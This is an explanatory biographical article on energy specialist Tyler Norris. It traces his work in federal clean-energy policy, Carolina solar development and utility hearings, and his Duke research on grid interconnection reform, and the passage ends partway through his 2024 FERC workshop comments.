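# Tyler Norris: career from energy policy and solar development to Duke research on flexible electricity demand

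## Grid basics and early career in federal energy policy, 2008–2017

Tyler H. Norris is an American energy specialist who worked in the federal government, market forecasting and solar development before starting a doctorate at Duke University in 2023. His best-known work, *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much new demand the US grid could serve if new customers, such as AI data centers, briefly cut their use when the grid is most strained. He joined Google in November 2025 (Duke Today, *Climate Pathfinder*, 2025). His career has moved from funding energy research to the more practical question of who gets connected to the grid and how fast.

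### Peak load, interconnection and the regulators

Power grids store little electricity, so planners build them for peak load, the highest demand a system meets in a season or year. The peak usually comes during a heat wave or cold snap, and much of the equipment sits idle the rest of the time. Norris said on the podcast of Paces, a company that works with developers on siting energy projects, that average load is 53% of peak load across the 22 largest US balancing authorities, the organizations that match electricity supply and demand in their regions.

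Before a new power plant or a large new customer can connect to the grid, it has to pass an interconnection study, in which engineers simulate the grid with the project attached and look for lines or transformers that would overload. If they find any, the project has to wait for network upgrades, meaning new or stronger grid equipment, and often has to pay for them.

The upgrades engineers require depend on the service the applicant wants. Firm service has to be available even when the grid is most stressed, so the study tests those hours. Non-firm service allows curtailment, a temporary cut in what a plant sends to the grid or what a customer draws from it. A non-firm project usually needs fewer upgrades and connects sooner, but during curtailment a plant loses some sales, and a customer has to run on its own generators or do less work for a few hours.

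State utility commissions approve the rates and investment plans of regulated utilities, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power markets. Norris's résumé, which he filed with Congress, lists testimony on fuel costs and utility plans before the North and South Carolina commissions, and comments to FERC on connecting generators to the grid. Some state cases also deal with such connections, so the division between state and federal regulation is not strict. Most of Texas has its own grid operator, ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

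### The case for public money, 2008–2012

Norris's résumé, unlike the shorter biographies of him, dates his jobs to the month. It lists him as a senior analyst and project director at the Breakthrough Institute, a policy research group in Oakland, California, from January 2008 to August 2009. In his publications up to 2016, which catalogs list under the name Teryn Norris, he repeatedly argued that making polluting energy more expensive would not be enough and that governments also had to pay directly to make clean energy cheap.

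In 2009 Norris analyzed the climate bill then before Congress, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. The Breakthrough Institute lists several of his short pieces from that spring and summer, including one on a reserve of permits that might let the cap rise by 10 percent.

The fullest version of the argument, *Rising Tigers, Sleeping Giant* (Atkinson, Shellenberger and colleagues, 2009), came out in November 2009. Norris was one of nine contributing authors, and Breakthrough published it jointly with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. The report compared what the governments of China, Japan, South Korea and the United States would invest in clean energy technology from 2009 to 2013. It covered spending on solar, wind, nuclear power, carbon capture, advanced vehicles, rail, the grid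 and efficiency, and also examined each country's research, factories and home market. It projected that the three Asian governments would invest $509 billion, about three times the United States' $172 billion. China accounted for $397 billion of the Asian total.

New energy technologies cost more than old ones, and because electricity is the same product whoever makes it, they have to compete almost entirely on price. Companies also hesitate to pay for research that rivals can copy. Public money lowers the risk and attracts private capital. Production then gets cheaper with scale and experience, and suppliers settle nearby, which makes it hard for latecomers to catch up. Atkinson and colleagues concluded that a carbon price and energy standards were necessary but too weak by themselves, and they called for large, direct federal investment in research, manufacturing, deployment and infrastructure.

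The $172 billion total assumed that the climate bill would pass. It never became law, so by the same method the gap was wider than the published one. The totals also counted planned rather than actual spending, and because they combined high-speed rail with solar cells, they are only a rough guide to who will sell more solar cells. The general direction held up better. *Rising Tigers, Sleeping Giant II*, ITIF's 2015 follow-up on solar, wind and nuclear power, found that US public research spending still trailed that of the Asian competitors, which were already seeing gains in research output and sales from it. However, ITIF had co-published the original report, so it was checking its own thesis.

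Norris also founded a nonprofit in 2009, Americans for Energy Leadership, which argued for federal investment in clean energy research and trained young people in energy policy. According to an author biography at HuffPost, he was its president until 2012, when it merged with the Pew Charitable Trusts to start a national policy initiative. He does not list the nonprofit on his résumé. He was a student for part of this time and earned a bachelor's degree in public policy from Stanford University in 2011.

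The HuffPost biography also credits him with a share in a 2007 proposal for $150 billion of clean energy investment, which the Obama campaign adopted and which "eventually shaped" the 2009 economic stimulus. His influence is hard to judge because such author biographies are promotional and many people were pressing similar ideas on the campaign.

### The Energy Department, 2012–2015

Norris entered the US Department of Energy in March 2012 as a special assistant to the secretary. In January 2013 he moved to the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy as a "tech-to-market" advisor, and from December 2014 to November 2015 he was a special advisor in the Office of Technology Transitions. Later biographies combine these three posts into one. His ITIF profile describes him as a special advisor to the secretary, which merges two titles that he lists separately.

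"Technology-to-market" work means turning a laboratory invention into a product that people buy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Technology Transfer Execution Plan 2016–2018* (2016) described two points where inventions stall. Public funding often ends before a technology is developed enough for a company to license. A start-up that does take it on may then find no early investors, and early-stage venture investment in clean energy had fallen by 85 percent between 2007 and 2014.

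The renewable energy office tried several remedies on a small scale. Its Lab-Corps program taught government scientists how commercialization works, and its Small Business Vouchers helped small firms use the national laboratories. Norris writes that he advised the assistant secretary on developing technology-to-market programs, but he does not name them.

Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz launched the Office of Technology Transitions in February 2015, and Norris describes himself as part of its core founding team. In its announcement, reprinted by the Los Alamos Daily Post, the Department of Energy said it spent more than $10 billion a year on research, mostly at universities and federal laboratories. The office was to coordinate the commercial side of that research across all 17 national laboratories. In *Technology transfer gets new emphasis at DOE*, Kramer (2015) quoted its acting director,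 Jetta Wong, on an "integrated, coordinated approach with the private sector".

The department was also behind on its legal obligations. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 required it to send Congress a technology transfer plan within 180 days and to use 0.9 percent of its applied energy research budget to match private money for promising technologies. The department's first plan is dated October 2016.

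The department had met the 0.9 percent rule without setting any money aside. At the end of a year, staff counted the research agreements that companies had already matched. For fiscal 2014 they found $40.7 million in matching funds, or 1.75 percent of the $2.32 billion applied research budget. The department's inspector general objected in 2014, and Congress then amended the law to refer to "future planned activities". From fiscal 2016, the new office ran an actual fund of nearly $20 million a year.

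In the plan, the department told Congress it aimed to move more inventions from the laboratories into companies and to bring more companies into the laboratories to use their equipment and expertise. The plan also set eight objectives, and much of its detail is administrative, such as simpler contracts, a single web portal for patents and facilities, and leave for scientists who want to start a company. Officials also repeated an outside commission's finding that almost anyone in the department's chain of approval could refuse a request, while only those at the top could grant it.

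Norris lists himself as the plan's lead author. The published version has no named author and came out eleven months after he left, but staff were already showing the laboratories a draft framework in August 2015, which fits his account.

Norris described the plan as a commercialization strategy for about $10 billion of annual research, but it gave nobody control over that research budget. It set out a way for the department to get more use from research it was already funding. The plan covered the national laboratories and left other recipients, such as universities, for possible later editions. The money attached to it was the commercialization fund, about 0.2 percent of the $10 billion.

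The 2016 plan outlasted the administration that wrote it. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, noted that the office had no director until January 2018 and that the plan remained the prevailing policy in the meantime.

### Forecasting power markets, 2016–2017

Norris told Paces that he then "caught the electricity bug". According to his résumé, he worked in New York from February 2016 to May 2017 as a director in the North American electricity service of S&P Global Platts, which sells energy prices and market analysis. His ITIF profile, which includes a December 2016 report by him, instead lists him as a director at PIRA Energy Group, an energy consultancy, where he co-led the services on alternative energy technologies.

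The PIRA and Platts positions are very probably the same job. S&P Global Platts (2016) announced in August 2016 that it was buying PIRA and completed the purchase on September 15. If Norris joined PIRA in February, he became a Platts employee seven months later without changing jobs, and the résumé uses the buyer's name for the whole period. This is an inference from the dates, but neither biography contradicts it.

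He wrote outlooks on US solar power, electricity storage and electric vehicles, and he advised utilities, investors and large oil and gas companies. The outlooks drew on two kinds of computer model that utilities and regulators also use.

A capacity-expansion model answers the question of what to build. It searches for the mix of new plants and retirements that serves expected load at the lowest total cost over a period of years or decades, counting construction, upkeep and fuel. Supply has to equal load in every hour the model covers, and there has to be a margin for breakdowns:

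firm capacity ≥ peak load × (1 + reserve margin)

A hypothetical power system with a peak load of 10,000 megawatts and a reserve margin of 15 percent needs 11,500 megawatts of capacity that planners can count on at the peak. A new customer who draws 500 megawatts at that hour raises the requirement by 575 megawatts, and somebody has to build that capacity. If the same customer draws nothing at the peak and does not create a new peak at another hour, the requirement does not change and the extra cost is mostly fuel.

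A production-cost model calculates how to run a given set of power plants, typically for each of the 8,760 hours in a year. It finds the cheapest combination that meets load while respecting how quickly plants can start, how low they can turn down and how much the lines can carry. The results include fuel use, emissions, hourly prices and the hours in which solar or wind plants are curtailed. Expansion models often represent a year by a sample of hours, because solving every hour over decades takes too much computing. Analysts therefore tend to choose a set of plants with an expansion model and test it with a production-cost model.

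### The Foreign Affairs article

Two months into the forecasting job, Norris wrote about research policy again, this time in the journal *Foreign Affairs* with Varun Sivaram, a physicist at the Council on Foreign Relations. *The Clean Energy Revolution* (Sivaram and Norris, 2016) argued that existing technology could not deliver a zero-carbon grid at a tolerable price. Solar and wind looked cheap, they wrote, partly because flexible fossil-fueled plants were compensating for swings in solar and wind output. As their share grew, solar and wind would oversupply the grid at certain hours, and each additional unit of their power would be worth less.

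Sivaram and Norris based their recommendations on two collapses in funding. Federal spending on energy research rose sharply after the oil shocks of the 1970s, then fell by more than half under President Reagan. Venture capitalists invested heavily after 2000 and stood to lose up to half of the $36 billion they put in between 2004 and 2014. Sivaram and Norris wanted Congress to at least double the $6.4 billion clean energy research budget, which over five years means growth of about 15 percent a year. Public funding for demonstration projects, the first full-scale trials of a technology, had dropped by over 90 percent when the stimulus ran out, and they wanted Congress to restore it. They also blamed the customers, electric utilities, which were regulated monopolies with little tolerance for risk and usually spent about 0.1 percent of revenue on research.

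In 2009, *Rising Tigers* presented Asian industrial spending as something to match. By 2016, Norris was instead describing Asian manufacturers as cost-cutters who made well-understood products, and blaming cheap Chinese panels for bankrupting American solar start-ups.

The sharpest criticism came from Joseph Romm, a former acting assistant secretary of energy whom Norris had attacked in a 2009 piece for Breakthrough. Romm argued that solar and wind were getting cheaper because people were building them, that their costs would keep falling, and that technologies still in the laboratory would arrive too late to matter by 2050.

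Sivaram replied in *Beyond Climate Confusion*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the earlier article had endorsed a carbon price and deployment as well as research, and that today's technologies could prepare the way for better ones. He conceded that Romm's case was stronger for solar. A developer had just offered to build a solar farm in Dubai for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, half the local price of power from natural gas, though Sivaram doubted that other countries could match that price.

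Norris made the case for research again in December 2016, in an ITIF report addressed to the incoming Trump administration. But large-scale solar was growing quickly with existing technology, and he told Paces that he "got impatient". In October 2017 he joined the solar developer Cypress Creek Renewables.

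## Solar development and utility hearings in the Carolinas, 2017–2023

At Cypress Creek Renewables, Norris worked first on the rules that determine whether a solar farm can make money, and later on developing solar farms. He lists his roles as director and then senior director of market development and policy from October 2017 to February 2022, and vice president of development from March 2022 to April 2023. The company's *Cypress Creek Team Members Promoted to New Roles* (2022) confirms the promotion. He led large-scale development in the Southeast, with nine staff and a portfolio of 3 gigawatts. That figure does not measure operating capacity, because developers' portfolios usually include projects they have not built and may never build.

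Norris told Paces that regulatory work took about 40 percent of his time in the job, and he told Duke Today that he spent about half his time before state utility commissions.

### From a site to a grid connection

A utility-scale solar developer starts by looking for cheap, open land near a power line with spare capacity. It leases the land or buys an option on it, seeks permits, and applies to the utility for an interconnection study. It also needs a buyer for the electricity, because lenders rarely finance a solar farm without a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract that fixes the price of its output. Construction starts only after these steps. The interconnection study is one of the least predictable, since a large bill for network upgrades can end a project after years of work.

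Most of the Carolinas have no competitive wholesale market where a solar farm can sell its power, as Texas does. Two subsidiaries of Duke Energy, Duke Energy Carolinas and Duke Energy Progress, supply about 96 percent of the utility power that North Carolinians use, according to the North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Annual Report Regarding Long Range Needs for Expansion of Electric Generation Facilities* (2022). For most developers there, Duke Energy is the only practical buyer, and it also studies their grid connections and owns both the power lines and competing power plants.

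The state commission is therefore the developer's main route of appeal. Norris commissioned computer simulations of prices, power flows and the risk of shortages so that solar companies could present their own numbers at hearings instead of arguing over the utility's.

### PURPA and avoided cost

Independent solar companies could sell power to Duke Energy largely because of a federal law, the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA). It requires utilities to buy power from "qualifying facilities", which include small renewable plants that meet certain standards. The utility pays its avoided cost, which is what it would have spent to generate the same power or buy it elsewhere. If a commission calculates that cost correctly, customers pay the same whichever plant supplies them.

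Avoided cost has two parts. The energy rate mainly covers the fuel the utility saves, and a plant earns it on all the power it delivers. The capacity rate covers the power plants the utility can avoid building, and Duke Energy pays it only for power delivered in certain hours. In the case where Norris testified, the North Carolina Utilities Commission's *Order Establishing Standard Rates and Contract Terms for Qualifying Facilities* (2020) assigned 90 percent of the capacity value to winter for Duke Energy Carolinas and all of it for Duke Energy Progress. Winter demand there peaks around dawn, when solar panels produce almost nothing.

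Long contracts fix rates based on a forecast, which can turn out too high. Qualifying solar capacity on Duke Energy's two systems grew from 125 megawatts in 2012 to 1,600 in 2016, and the commission began to worry that customers were overpaying. In October 2017 it cut back the standard contract. By the next review, that contract ran for ten years and was open only to plants of 1 megawatt or less. Larger plants had to compete in a utility solicitation, negotiate, or accept a rate that changed every two years. Plant owners therefore had good reason to keep contracts signed under the earlier, higher rates.

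### The South Carolina fuel case

In 2019, Norris testified for the South Carolina Solar Business Alliance, a trade group, in docket 2019-2-E, the annual review of fuel costs at South Carolina Electric & Gas. Witnesses in these reviews also disputed avoided cost, which gave solar companies a reason to take part. A year earlier, Glick (2018), in *Corrected Direct Testimony of Devi Glick*, had challenged the same utility's avoided-cost calculations on behalf of two environmental groups. Norris's résumé lists the docket and his client, but not his position or the result.

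A 2019 South Carolina law required the commission to open separate avoided-cost dockets and to approve each utility's rates at least every two years. In one of them, Dominion Energy, which had bought South Carolina Electric & Gas, argued that large solar farms had no capacity value because its demand peaked on winter mornings. The commission disagreed in December 2019, as Solar Industry's *Utility-Scale Solar Survives in South Carolina* reported, but credited solar with only 4 percent of its rated capacity.

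### The battery case in North Carolina

A battery can store midday solar power and deliver it when demand is higher. In June 2019 the North Carolina commission asked what should happen when the owner of a solar farm with an existing contract adds a battery, including whether the plant should keep its old rates. Norris testified on the question in docket E-100, Sub 158, for the North Carolina Sustainable Energy Association (NCSEA), an advocacy group that named him its Clean Energy Leader of the Year in 2019.

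Duke Energy wanted owners to get its consent first and then sign a new or modified contract at current rates. It had already committed to buying the output of more than 3,600 megawatts of qualifying plants at rates from 2014 or earlier, which it considered outdated. It argued that new equipment would let owners sell more energy at prices that no longer matched the costs Duke avoided by buying it. It also said its meters could not separate battery output from solar output.

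Norris replied that the standard contract did not bar owners from changing equipment or the hours of delivery. He said the commission had accepted hundreds of amendments to other projects without cancelling their right to the original rates. He considered owners fully entitled to add batteries but offered to accept a compromise from the Public Staff, the state agency that represents utility customers. Under the compromise, the plant would keep its old rate for its original output and earn the current rate for the rest.

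A hypothetical solar farm illustrates the money at stake. It sells 10,000 megawatt-hours a year at an old rate of $60 per megawatt-hour, while the current rate is $35. A battery lets it deliver another 1,000 megawatt-hours by storing energy that its equipment would otherwise waste.

| Arrangement | Original output | Extra output | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No battery | $60 | none | $600,000 |
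| Old rate for everything | $60 | $60 | $660,000 |
| Current rate for everything | $35 | $35 | $385,000 |
| Public Staff compromise | $60 | $35 | $635,000 |

If the current rate applied to all output, the owner would lose $215,000 a year by adding a battery, so nobody would add one. The compromise leaves $35,000 a year to pay for the battery, which may not be enough. Norris therefore made it a condition that the battery's output earn the ten-year avoided-cost rate. He said a five-year rate would remove most or all of the capacity payment and leave the equipment "wholly unfinanceable".

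In *Responsive Testimony of Devi Glick*, Glick (2019) went further than the compromise. She compared a solar farm with a factory that sells power made from its waste steam. If the factory changed its hours and the steam came at a more valuable time, the utility could not order it to change back. She proposed keeping the old rates but moving the best-paid hours to match the current peaks. Her proposal addressed the timing of deliveries but left customers paying prices the utility considered too high.

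Duke Energy's main witness, Glen Snider, answered that customers would at best break even under the compromise. He said the owner would run the battery to maximize its own revenue and collect the full avoided cost, while competitive bidding might get the same service for less. He also said that a ten-year rate conflicted with a 2017 state law. Dominion Energy, the other large utility in the case, was more open to the compromise, calling it reasonable in principle.

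In April 2020, the commission approved Duke Energy's contract language, which required the utility's consent to add a battery, and refused to let owners sell additional energy at old rates. It was closer to Norris on the wider policy, agreeing that removing barriers to storage was especially important in North Carolina, which had more large-scale solar than any state except California. But it found the metering and contract questions too unsettled to rule on the compromise, and ordered Duke Energy to hold talks with the other parties and report by September 2020.

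Norris had also argued that batteries could smooth a solar farm's output enough to make a new Duke Energy charge unnecessary. The utility wanted to deduct $1.10 or $2.39 per megawatt-hour, depending on the subsidiary, to cover the reserves it needed to balance solar power. The commission allowed the deduction for new contracts but exempted plants that agreed to operate in a way that substantially reduced the need for reserves.

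### H.951 and the Carbon Plan

Governor Roy Cooper appointed Norris to his Carbon Policy Working Group in 2020, according to the biography published with the flexible-load study by Norris and colleagues. The group advised on a state standard for cutting emissions from electricity. The main targets were already in an October 2019 state plan, which called for cutting power-sector emissions to 70 percent below 2005 levels by 2030 and for carbon neutrality by 2050.

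Cooper signed those targets into law on October 13, 2021, in House Bill 951 (H.951). According to the North Carolina Utilities Commission's summary, the law required the commission to take all reasonable steps to meet them at Duke Energy's power plants, adopt a Carbon Plan by the end of 2022 and review it every two years. The commission had to choose the least-cost path and keep the grid at least as reliable as before, but could extend the 2030 deadline in some circumstances. Duke Energy would own 55 percent of any solar capacity chosen under the plan and buy the other 45 percent from independent companies, which both guaranteed and capped the share available to developers such as Cypress Creek.

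On his résumé, Norris describes H.951 as the region's first net-zero standard for electricity. Virginia had passed a law in 2020 aimed at carbon-free power by 2050, so this is true only if the region excludes Virginia.

In July 2025 the legislature overrode Governor Josh Stein's veto of Senate Bill 266, which repealed the 2030 target and kept the one for 2050.

The commission developed the first Carbon Plan in docket E-100, Sub 179. Duke Energy proposed four possible mixes of power plants in May 2022, and the expert hearing that September took nearly three weeks. Norris testified for the Clean Power Suppliers Association, a trade group he co-chaired. He told Duke Today that he was most occupied with how quickly solar projects could connect to the grid.

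Users of a planning model limit how much solar it can add each year to the amount they think the utility can connect. If they set that limit too low, the model adds other sources, such as gas plants, even where more solar would have been cheaper. If they set it too high, the plan relies on power plants that may not be ready when the utility needs them.

The association's consultants, the Brattle Group, and NCSEA's allies proposed buying solar faster over the next few years, without requiring new gas plants in the first two. NCSEA's *NC Utilities Commission’s Carbon Plan Order* described the proposal as consistent with modeling submitted by Apple, Google and Meta, though NCSEA was not a neutral judge of it. Duke Energy asked for the flexibility not to commit to any one path.

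On December 30, 2022, the commission largely granted that request in its *Order Adopting Initial Carbon Plan and Providing Direction for Future Planning*. It concentrated on near-term steps and declined to choose a single plan, which NCLCV complained about in *Utilities Commission Issues Carbon Plan Order*. The commission allowed Duke Energy to plan for new gas plants and to spend money developing nuclear ones. It also directed the utility to buy 2,350 megawatts of new solar, on top of 1,200 it had ordered separately that November. The total was about one and a half times the 2,300 megawatts of qualifying solar that Duke Energy's systems had accumulated by late 2018.

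Both sides could find fault with the solar figure. The Eastern North Carolina Now opinion piece *How Do the Carbon Plan’s Mandates Align with State Law?* questioned whether the grid could absorb so much solar and stay reliable. Clean energy groups still thought Duke Energy was connecting plants too slowly, and *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Michael Goggin* (2024) argued for faster methods in the next round of planning.

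### Why connections were slow

Duke Energy at first studied applications one at a time. A project could trigger a costly upgrade and then drop out, so engineers had to restudy the projects behind it. In October 2020 the commission approved a switch to studying projects in groups, according to the North Carolina Utilities Commission Public Staff's *Annual Report to the General Assembly* (2020). Projects in a group could share the cost of an upgrade, but state rules still required a study for firm service, even for solar farms that contributed little at the winter peak. That requirement made upgrades more likely.

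In 2022 Duke Energy proposed its "Red Zone" upgrades to relieve some of the worst grid bottlenecks in areas where developers wanted to connect many solar projects, without waiting for a particular project to trigger the work. According to Norris's *Beyond FERC Order 2023* (2023), a policy brief for Duke University, the commission accepted the upgrades later in 2022 but refused to include them in the starting assumptions for that year's group study and solar purchase.

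That second decision changed the ranking of bids. A solar farm may cause no overload if engineers assume that the line it connects to has already been strengthened, but if they assume the old line, the farm needs the upgrade, and the utility adds the cost to the farm's bid when comparing offers. Some solar projects therefore looked more expensive because of upgrades that the commission had already approved to make solar cheaper. Norris took this criticism from comments by two trade groups in which he had held office. Both groups represented companies that stood to gain from a different ruling.

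### The price of unpaid curtailment

Even after a solar farm connected to the grid, the utility could sometimes curtail its output. Under PURPA, a utility could curtail qualifying plants only in system emergencies and only after turning down its own plants. The contract for Duke Energy's 2022 solar purchase allowed curtailment for almost any reason. Each year, Duke Energy Progress could curtail up to 10 percent of a plant's expected output without paying for it, and Duke Energy Carolinas could curtail up to 5 percent. Above those caps, the utility had to pay the contract price for curtailed power.

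Norris argued that customers would pay for the unpaid share anyway. Bidders had no market prices from which to forecast curtailment, so most would assume the worst and raise their bids to cover it:

bid price = price needed ÷ (1 − share expected to go unpaid)

A bidder who needs $40 per megawatt-hour and expects the full 10 percent to go unpaid must bid $40 ÷ 0.9, or about $44.40. If the plant can produce 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and Duke Energy curtails a tenth of that, the owner sells 90,000 and receives the $4 million it needs. If Duke Energy curtails nothing, customers pay about $4.44 million for the same plant. If the contract paid for all curtailed power, the owner could bid $40 and customers would pay $4 million either way.

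The size of the effect depends on how cautious bidders are. A developer that expects little curtailment can win with a lower bid, but it bears the loss if curtailment is higher than expected. Norris reasoned from bidders' incentives and gave no data on actual bids.

Norris suggested paying solar farms a fixed monthly amount per megawatt of capacity and letting the utility control their output. The utility could then turn a plant down whenever that saved money, or hold it below full output so it could raise production quickly later. He cited a simulation of a Florida utility showing that this kind of control could cut solar curtailment by more than half once solar supplied over 20 percent of the power. A fixed payment gives the owner less reason to maximize production, so Norris proposed adding performance guarantees or a bonus for power delivered at peak hours.

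### Leaving for a doctorate

By the time he left Cypress Creek, Norris had also been vice chair of the Carolinas Clean Energy Business Association. The magazine *Business North Carolina* put him on its 2023 list of the state's leading figures in energy. In 2022 he and Justin Gillis, a former *New York Times* reporter, wrote an essay for that newspaper called "Here is What Is Really Strangling the Energy Transition".

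Norris told Paces that the regulatory work was the part of the job he loved most. It had convinced him that utility hearings lacked deep technical expertise. He told Duke Today that a small group of state and federal commissioners made many of the decisions about the power system, and that he thought he could be more useful to them if he understood the modeling methods much better. He left Cypress Creek in April 2023 and began a doctorate that August at Duke University in Durham, where he already lived.

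## Doctoral research on connecting generators, 2023–2024

Norris was a PhD student in energy systems at Duke's Nicholas School of the Environment from August 2023, according to his résumé. He held a four-year James B. Duke Fellowship, which goes to fewer than 3 percent of the university's doctoral students. He worked in the GRACE Lab, where Dalia Patiño-Echeverri leads research on risk and uncertainty in power systems, but published his policy reports through a separate Duke body, the Nicholas Institute for Energy, Environment & Sustainability.

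His brief *Beyond FERC Order 2023* came out on August 23, 2023, the month he enrolled, so he must have drawn mostly on his years as a developer. Duke Today later described a 2023 paper on interconnection and load growth that he "co-authored", but the brief has only one author and deals with connecting generators.

### What Order 2023 changed

At the end of 2022, about 10,000 projects with more than 2,000 gigawatts of capacity were waiting to connect to the US grid, which had 1,250 gigawatts installed. A typical plant finished that year had taken five years from application to operation, compared with less than two in 2008. FERC issued Order 2023 in late July 2023 to shorten the wait.

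The order required utilities and grid operators to study applications in groups and favor projects that were ready to build, instead of taking applications one by one in the order they arrived. Developers had to show that they controlled their sites, pay deposits, and accept withdrawal penalties that rose as a project advanced. Grid operators faced penalties for finishing studies late, according to ACORE's *Interconnection Barriers Continue and Fundamental Reforms are Needed* (2026), an issue brief from a clean energy industry group.

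Commissioner Allison Clements supported the order but doubted that it would be enough. In a statement that FERC published with it, she suggested three deeper changes: planning transmission lines ahead of applications, tying interconnection to utilities' competitive purchases of power, and using "connect and manage" for projects that do not need firm service. Norris built his brief around these three ideas. He pointed out that group studies were not new and that their results were unclear in regions that already used them.

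### Firm and energy-only service

Since 2003, FERC has required most transmission providers, the utilities and grid operators that run the lines, to offer generators two kinds of interconnection service. For Network Resource Interconnection Service (NRIS), the firm option, engineers model the grid at peak load with the new plant at full output. They then simulate failures of lines, transformers and other generators to see whether the power would still reach customers. A plant that passes, with upgrades if necessary, can earn capacity payments for being available when the system is short of power.

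Energy Resource Interconnection Service (ERIS), or energy-only service, is the non-firm option. A plant can use whatever room the grid has at the moment, but it usually gets no capacity payments. At the end of 2022, 81 percent of active US interconnection requests were for the firm option, Network Resource Interconnection Service (NRIS).

FERC had never specified what an ERIS study should include, and it declined to do so in Order 2023. Some utilities studied both services the same way. Cypress Creek told FERC about a group of ERIS requests that had triggered upgrades on three systems, up to 1,000 miles away.

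Norris collected several remedies from developers' filings. Grid operators could study ERIS projects separately and first, so their results would not change whenever an NRIS project dropped out. They could also simulate every hour of the year instead of a few stressful moments, which would show how often a line overloads and whether curtailing generators occasionally would cost less than building a new line.

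Another remedy was a uniform threshold for charging ERIS plants for upgrades, based on the share of a plant's output that flows over a given line. Suppose 15 percent of a 100-megawatt plant's output would flow over an overloaded line. The plant's developer would have to pay toward the upgrade under a 10 percent threshold but not under a 20 percent one, even though the plant adds 15 megawatts to the line in both cases. Several developers and trade groups wanted 20 percent everywhere, which would have spared many of their own projects from upgrade charges.

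### Connect and manage in Texas

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, treats every generator as energy-only. It does not charge developers for network upgrades, so a plant can connect before anyone has strengthened the wider grid. ERCOT chooses the cheapest mix of plants that keeps every line within its limit. When a line is full, some of the plants behind it have to produce less, and prices rise on the far side, where more expensive plants have to supply customers. ERCOT publishes the cost of this congestion, and its planners use the figures to decide which lines are worth strengthening.

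The name "connect and manage" comes from a similar British reform of 2010. Norris called the usual American system "invest and connect", because the developer generally has to pay for upgrades before the plant can run at full output.

Norris's main evidence was a comparison of ERCOT with PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator. In 2021 and 2022, ERCOT connected 2.5 times as much capacity as PJM with about half the peak load, or roughly five times as much per megawatt of peak load. The drawback was curtailment, which in 2022 cut about 9 percent of the output available from ERCOT's large solar plants and 5 percent of that from wind.

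The gap with PJM is large, but comparing two regions cannot show how much of it comes from the study rules. Texas also has strong sun and wind and plenty of open land, and PJM was overhauling its queue at the time.

Connect and manage also depends on good transmission planning, since congestion will keep growing if nobody builds the lines that prices justify. Norris cited a 2023 report card that gave Texas a D+ for transmission planning, and he noted that critics mainly faulted how ERCOT weighed the costs and benefits of new lines. He considered planning as important as better ERIS rules. He proposed taking major upgrades out of individual interconnection studies and deciding on them in a separate planning process. Connecting plants sooner would in turn help planners, because they would know where the plants were and what their power cost.

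### Could any plant connect?

Norris took the theoretical case from a 2023 paper by Jacob Mays, who studies electricity markets at Cornell University. Mays argued that the grid can always physically accommodate a new generator without upgrades, because operators can leave it switched off. If engineers find an overload in a study, they must have assumed a pattern of output that operators could avoid in real time. Reliability therefore need not be a reason to demand upgrades, as long as operators account for the lines' limits when deciding which plants run.

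Suppose a gas plant already uses all 100 megawatts that a line can carry, and a developer wants to add an 80-megawatt solar farm behind the same line. Engineers who assume that both plants run at full output will plan for 180 megawatts and require an upgrade. On a sunny afternoon, an operator could instead take 80 megawatts from the solar farm and only 20 from the gas plant, which would save fuel. Mays concluded that requiring enough capacity for both plants at full output protects the older one from competition.

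The argument shows that connecting is possible, but not that it is worthwhile. A solar farm that is usually off cannot repay its lenders, and a new plant's revenue becomes less certain as other plants connect to the same line. Norris also acknowledged that, outside Texas, investors rely on some protection for a plant's right to deliver its power, because their income depends partly on capacity payments.

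Mays proposed a "financial interconnection right" to address the revenue problem. The developer would pay the grid operator a fixed fee, and the operator would take on some of the congestion risk. Mays thought transmission planners or owners should carry more of this risk because, unlike the developer, they can expand the network. Norris considered the idea plausible for regions with public prices and congestion data, but called it complex.

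### Summer studies for a winter problem

Norris's clearest example of a study that didn't fit its purpose came from the Carolinas. In the firm-service studies that state rules required, Duke Energy tested solar farms under summer load, when they produce a lot of power and are more likely to overload a line. But the utility's risk of shortages was concentrated on winter mornings, so it gave new solar farms without batteries almost no credit toward meeting peak load.

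So developers could end up paying to make their power deliverable at peak load, even though the utility counted on little of that power at those times. Norris did not dispute that the overloads were real. A line can overload on a July afternoon regardless of conditions in January, but the utility could turn the solar farm down then instead of rebuilding the line.

ERIS would be harder to finance in the Carolinas than in Texas because the region has no wholesale market. Norris noted that in regions without one, few if any independent plants under the federal purchase law had found financing on contracts shorter than ten years. His main proposed solution was the fixed monthly payment per megawatt that he also recommended in place of unpaid curtailment.

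A utility would also struggle to compare bids. If it bought solar power on an ERIS basis, a farm in a congested area could look cheap because its bid left out the cost of future curtailment. Norris suggested also studying each bid as NRIS and adding the resulting upgrade cost to its score as a "shadow" price, without making the developer build the upgrades. He conceded that a poor estimate could lead the utility to pick the wrong bid, but he doubted that the estimates would be much less reliable than existing studies, which also depend on forecasts.

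ERIS also posed a problem for batteries, because much of their value comes from supplying power at peak demand, and ERIS plants generally cannot sell capacity. Norris proposed that a solar farm with a battery use ERIS for the panels and NRIS only for the battery. The developer of a 100-megawatt solar farm with a 40-megawatt battery would then request 40 megawatts of firm service instead of 100.

### The 2024 FERC workshop

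FERC held a workshop on generator interconnection on September 10 and 11, 2024, in docket AD24-9-000, and asked participants about the advantages and disadvantages of making ERIS more like the Texas system. Norris had filed his answers on August 26 as *Pre-Workshop Comments and Exhibit of Tyler H. Norris of Duke University*. They included a new simulation by Norris and Ryan Watts, a Cypress Creek engineer who had previously managed transmission planning at a Nevada utility.

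Norris and Watts reran a study that Duke Energy Progress had published that April. The utility's study covered 24 solar projects, some with batteries, totaling 1,858 megawatts. It found that the projects needed $470 million in upgrades, which would take an average of four and a half years to complete after the developers signed their interconnection agreements. About $350 million of this was for overloaded lines and transformers. Using the utility's data, Norris and Watts fully reproduced 36 of the 44 relevant overloads, whose upgrades would cost $290 million.

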